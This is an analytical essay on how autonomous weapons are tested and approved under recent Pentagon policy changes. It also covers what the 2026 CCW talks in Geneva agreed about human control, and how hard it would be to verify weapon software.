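Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody independent of a weapon's developers would judge its tests. For autonomous weapons, the office oversees test standards, approves the test plans of major programmes, and can order new tests after a software change.

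In a May 2025 memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions. About half as many people now have to decide which changes need another test, while the number of autonomous weapons and software versions is growing. They could still do the work well if the Pentagon removed only duplication, but no public study shows how the cuts have affected the quality of testing.

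On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer would lead. The command does not yet exist, but his memo that day set up Project Agincourt to prepare a path to it by 1 October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders issued near-term deadlines two months later.

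Project Agincourt is supposed to create a buying process that brings together operators, developers and manufacturers and emphasises rapid testing and fielding. This could involve operators in testing early enough to change the design, as Hawley would prefer, but it could also make testing less independent. The National Law Review expects one task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment, and a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. An organisation that has promised to deploy a weapon by a certain date has a reason to interpret doubtful test results generously.

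The Pentagon has changed how it approves weapons that shoot down drones. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon. Each service must accept relevant test results from the others and may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Many of these weapons may be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09 because they defend bases, which makes ordinary tests and safety reviews more important.

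### Faster fielding or fuller testing?

The first argument for faster testing and approval is that waiting can also kill people. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In Ukraine, equipment can become obsolete before a year of testing is finished. Soldiers who use an early version may also find problems that testers had not imagined.

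Fuller testing can make a weapon safer and commanders more willing to use it. Fielding a weapon early gains little if its first serious mistake leads to restrictions like those that sidelined Patriot in 2003. Combat is also a poor substitute for testing when nobody can establish afterwards what the weapon hit or why.

Suppose drones kill one person a month at a base, and a new automatic gun would prevent half of those deaths. If the gun were held back for six more months of testing, three more people would die on average. But ten friendly helicopters also fly past the base each day, or about 1,800 in six months. If the gun made no mistaken attacks on helicopters in 300 trials, its true rate of such attacks might be 1 in 10,000, in which case it would probably attack none of the 1,800. The rate might also be almost 1 per cent, in which case it would attack about 18. Either rate is consistent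 with the trials, so they are not enough to decide whether to field the gun without restrictions.

If helicopters fly only during two known hours a day, the commander could instead require an operator's consent to fire during those hours and let the gun fire automatically during the other 22. If attacks are spread evenly across the day, the gun would still fire automatically at about 92 per cent of them. The enemy might learn the timetable and attack during those two hours, or a helicopter might return late, so the base would also need a way to switch the gun's mode quickly. This is still much better than leaving the gun in a warehouse or letting it fire automatically at all hours.

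Interim approval is therefore a good idea if it comes with limits on use, an expiry date and continued testing by people who did not build the weapon. The Pentagon's memo makes this possible by allowing conditional and time-limited approvals, but its incentives favour approval. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, in a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no similar rule for approvals.

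## Human control in the Geneva treaty talks

Directive 3000.09 applies only to American forces. In Geneva, diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible "instrument", which could be a binding treaty or a political declaration. In November the member states allowed two years to develop it, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

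### Three standards for one munition

Suppose the commander sends the loitering munition into its ten-kilometre-square search area at 14:00 to attack one model of radar. It has two hours, because friendly transport aircraft are due to cross the valley at 16:00. The standard of control that applies determines what people must do during those two hours.

The best-known standard is *meaningful human control*. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists four elements that earlier reviews found in existing definitions. The operator needs training and clear information, and must have enough time to think and be able to intervene. The weapon must be predictable and reliable, which requires extensive testing. Somebody must be accountable for it from design to disposal. On this reading, an operator has to supervise a munition throughout its search and be able to stop each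 attack.

The American standard, *appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force*, does not specify who must exercise the judgment or when. A commander who knows the munition's weaknesses and has good reason to think the target area is empty of civilians could satisfy it before launch. The word "appropriate" also lets the level vary, so the same commander might need an operator in contact with the munition if the area contained a town.

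Hepworth and colleagues propose *meaningful human command* instead. They base it on mission command, a philosophy many Western armies share, in which a commander states an operation's purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. The commander would tell the munition to keep the valley safe for the aircraft until they have crossed. The munition could then choose its route and which radar to attack first.

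| Standard | Commander | Operator | If the link fails at 14:40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Sets limits and keeps an operator in contact | Supervises the search and can stop each attack | The munition stops attacking |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Judges whether the munition suits the target, place and time | Needs training and clear controls, but not always a link | It may continue within its limits until 16:00 |
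| Meaningful human command | States the purpose, limits and acceptable risk | May have no role after launch | It continues, and may change its plan to suit the purpose |

Hepworth and colleagues argue that continuous human control is impossible when an enemy can cut the link between operator and weapon, and that it wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful. They find it paradoxical to build autonomous weapons and then restrict them until they are barely autonomous. They also reject the idea that such weapons leave nobody responsible, because people always make the series of decisions that leads to their use.

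A munition, however, does not understand a purpose as a soldier does. If the transport aircraft turned back at 15:00, a soldier who saw them go would know there was no longer a reason to attack. The munition would attack anyway unless somebody had programmed it to check. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this in their table of mission command principles, which marks mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable.

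An earlier version of the idea, which they credit to a 2023 paper by Devitt, seems more practical. It uses directives written in advance, like those that tell doctors how to treat a patient who can no longer speak. The commander might write, "If the link fails, attack only radars that are transmitting." But this directive limits what the munition may attack, and a commander could set the same limit under the American standard.

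### What remains when the link fails

People can control the munition by limiting the weapon itself, limiting where they use it, and interacting with it during the attack, though only interacting with it needs a radio link.

Limits on the weapon include the types of target it may attack, the time at which it must stop and the edges of its search area. The munition stores them on board, so they still apply after jamming cuts the link. However, they depend on its own equipment. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the munition has to estimate its position from its own movements, and the estimate gets worse with time. Suppose the error can grow by 20 metres a minute. After an hour the munition could be 1.2 kilometres from where its software places it. To be sure of staying inside the square, it would have to keep that far from every edge:

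**(10 − 2 × 1.2)² ≈ 58 square kilometres, out of 100**

After two hours, only 27 square kilometres would be left. A munition that did not allow for the error could search more of the valley, but it might also attack a radar outside the area the commander had approved.

Limits on where people use the munition, such as choosing a valley with no villages or having troops close the road through it, do not depend on the munition's equipment and still apply after the link is lost. But if refugees enter the valley at 15:00 on a track that nobody closed, the commander may find out and have no way to update the munition.

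Interaction is the only means of control that lets an operator respond to such a surprise, and it requires a working link. The commander can decide beforehand whether the munition should continue, circle or fly home if the link is lost, but nobody can change that choice after the loss.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its non-binding report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

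The definition depends on what a weapon can do. On the last day of the talks, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition and that the purpose a weapon was designed for does not matter. The munition would therefore count even if its makers had meant operators to select every radar, as long as it could also select them itself. He added that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, which matches the distinction in the American directive.

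The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from nine months earlier, had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The change in word order may matter, because "human" now clearly describes the judgment but not necessarily the control. A government could argue that software which keeps a munition inside its square counts as control.

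Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that it allows autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. If other countries share Türkiye's interpretation, the munition could continue its search after losing its link.

The provisions on testing became weaker during the talks. According to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the July draft required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and required a weapon's way of identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped predictability,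 reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. In den Bosch described the measures the group agreed on as a broad range of steps to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life. They rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects. That requirement could justify rigorous tests, but it does not specify how many an army should run or what conditions to include.

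In 2023 the group called for adequate training and for limits on the types of targets and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. In den Bosch did not single out training in his summary, but the 2026 group's mandate was to build on such earlier conclusions.

The July draft also prohibited using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. By then, the group had removed a stricter rule that would have allowed autonomous attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

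### The review conference in November

Before the member states met from 16 to 20 November, campaigners asked them to negotiate a treaty within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations but could not get consensus.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An expert group has two years to develop an instrument, which could be a binding protocol to the convention, and to recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open",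 A News reports.

About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press, relaying Reuters. The ICRC reports that 163 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, but that resolution called for negotiating "an instrument", which a state could support without wanting a treaty. Neither majority was enough under the consensus rule.

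### The arguments for and against a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon could attack people autonomously without a serious risk of hitting civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

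The ICRC considers targets like radars less dangerous because they are less likely than, for example, a bus to become civilian objects. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon. The ICRC's proposals would therefore still allow the munition to search for and attack radars. The proposed ban on targeting people would not prevent this, even though an attack could kill the radar's crew, because the radar would trigger the attack, not the crew.

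Austria wants a treaty partly for legal clarity. Its delegate warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law, and said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes. Brazil's ambassador complained in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough. Both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States wanted the September text to allow flexibility in how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. In March, the American delegation reportedly proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgment and care". Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose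 its form, and it claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Israel also opposed the plan for binding rules in November, according to Khaama Press, which gives no separate reason for its position.

Existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on hospitals and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and a treaty that only repeated this would add little. Russia's claim about civilian harm could be right in some cases, since one accurate munition may endanger fewer people than an artillery barrage. But existing law gives little guidance on how long a munition may search without contact, or how much testing its software needs. If each state decides these questions for itself, two armies could use the same munition in the same valley under very different limits, and both could claim to have it under human control.

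### Could anyone check a weapon's software?

Any agreement would be hard to verify. The CCW has no inspectors, and Türkiye said that each state would carry out the legal reviews in the September text according to its own obligations. An outside inspector would also have trouble deciding which weapons the text covers.

Suppose an army owns two munitions with cameras that differ only in their software. One can attack only radars that an operator has selected, while the other can search by itself. An inspector could not tell them apart by their wings, engines or warheads, and a technician could turn one into the other by loading a file. If "capable" refers to the software installed today, the army could remove the search mode before an inspection and restore it afterwards. If it includes any software the munition could run, it would cover many armed drones whose owners have never used them autonomously.

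Inspectors could ask to see the software, but Türkiye also insisted that the text does not require states to share source code or training data. Its concern is understandable, because an enemy with the code could design better decoys. Even with full access, inspectors could not tell from the code how a learned component would behave.

A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, offers a partial solution. It could show that the munition carries the version the army's lawyers reviewed, without revealing how the software works. However, the inspector would have to trust the equipment that reads the fingerprint, and the fingerprint would not show whether that version is safe. If the army updates the software every month, an inspector who visits once a year would also check only one version in 12.

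| Agreed requirement | What an inspector could examine | How an update affects the check |
|---|---|---|
| The definition covers weapons capable of selecting and engaging targets | Whether the installed software has such a mode | It can add or remove the mode |
| People exercise control and judgment | Orders, training records and settings chosen before launch | It can change what a setting does |
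| People can understand the use and anticipated effects | Test results and commanders' knowledge of the weapon | The results may describe an older version |

Records would be easier to check than behaviour. Before each launch, a unit could store the software version, the permitted targets, the area, the time limit, the instruction for a lost link and the name of the commander who approved them. This record would survive the munition's destruction. After a mistaken attack, investigators could see what the commander had decided and run the same software version in a simulator. The removal of traceability matters because, although states can still keep such records, an agreement that required them would give investigators specific records to request.

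Limits built into hardware are easier to verify than either. A munition like the original Harpy, which finds radars by their transmissions, cannot recognise a person if it carries no other sensor, and no software update can change that. An inspector could open the nose to check for other sensors. Once engineers add a camera, an update might let the munition search for people as well. But banning cameras to make inspection easier would also remove the sensor that lets an operator notice an ambulance beside the radar.
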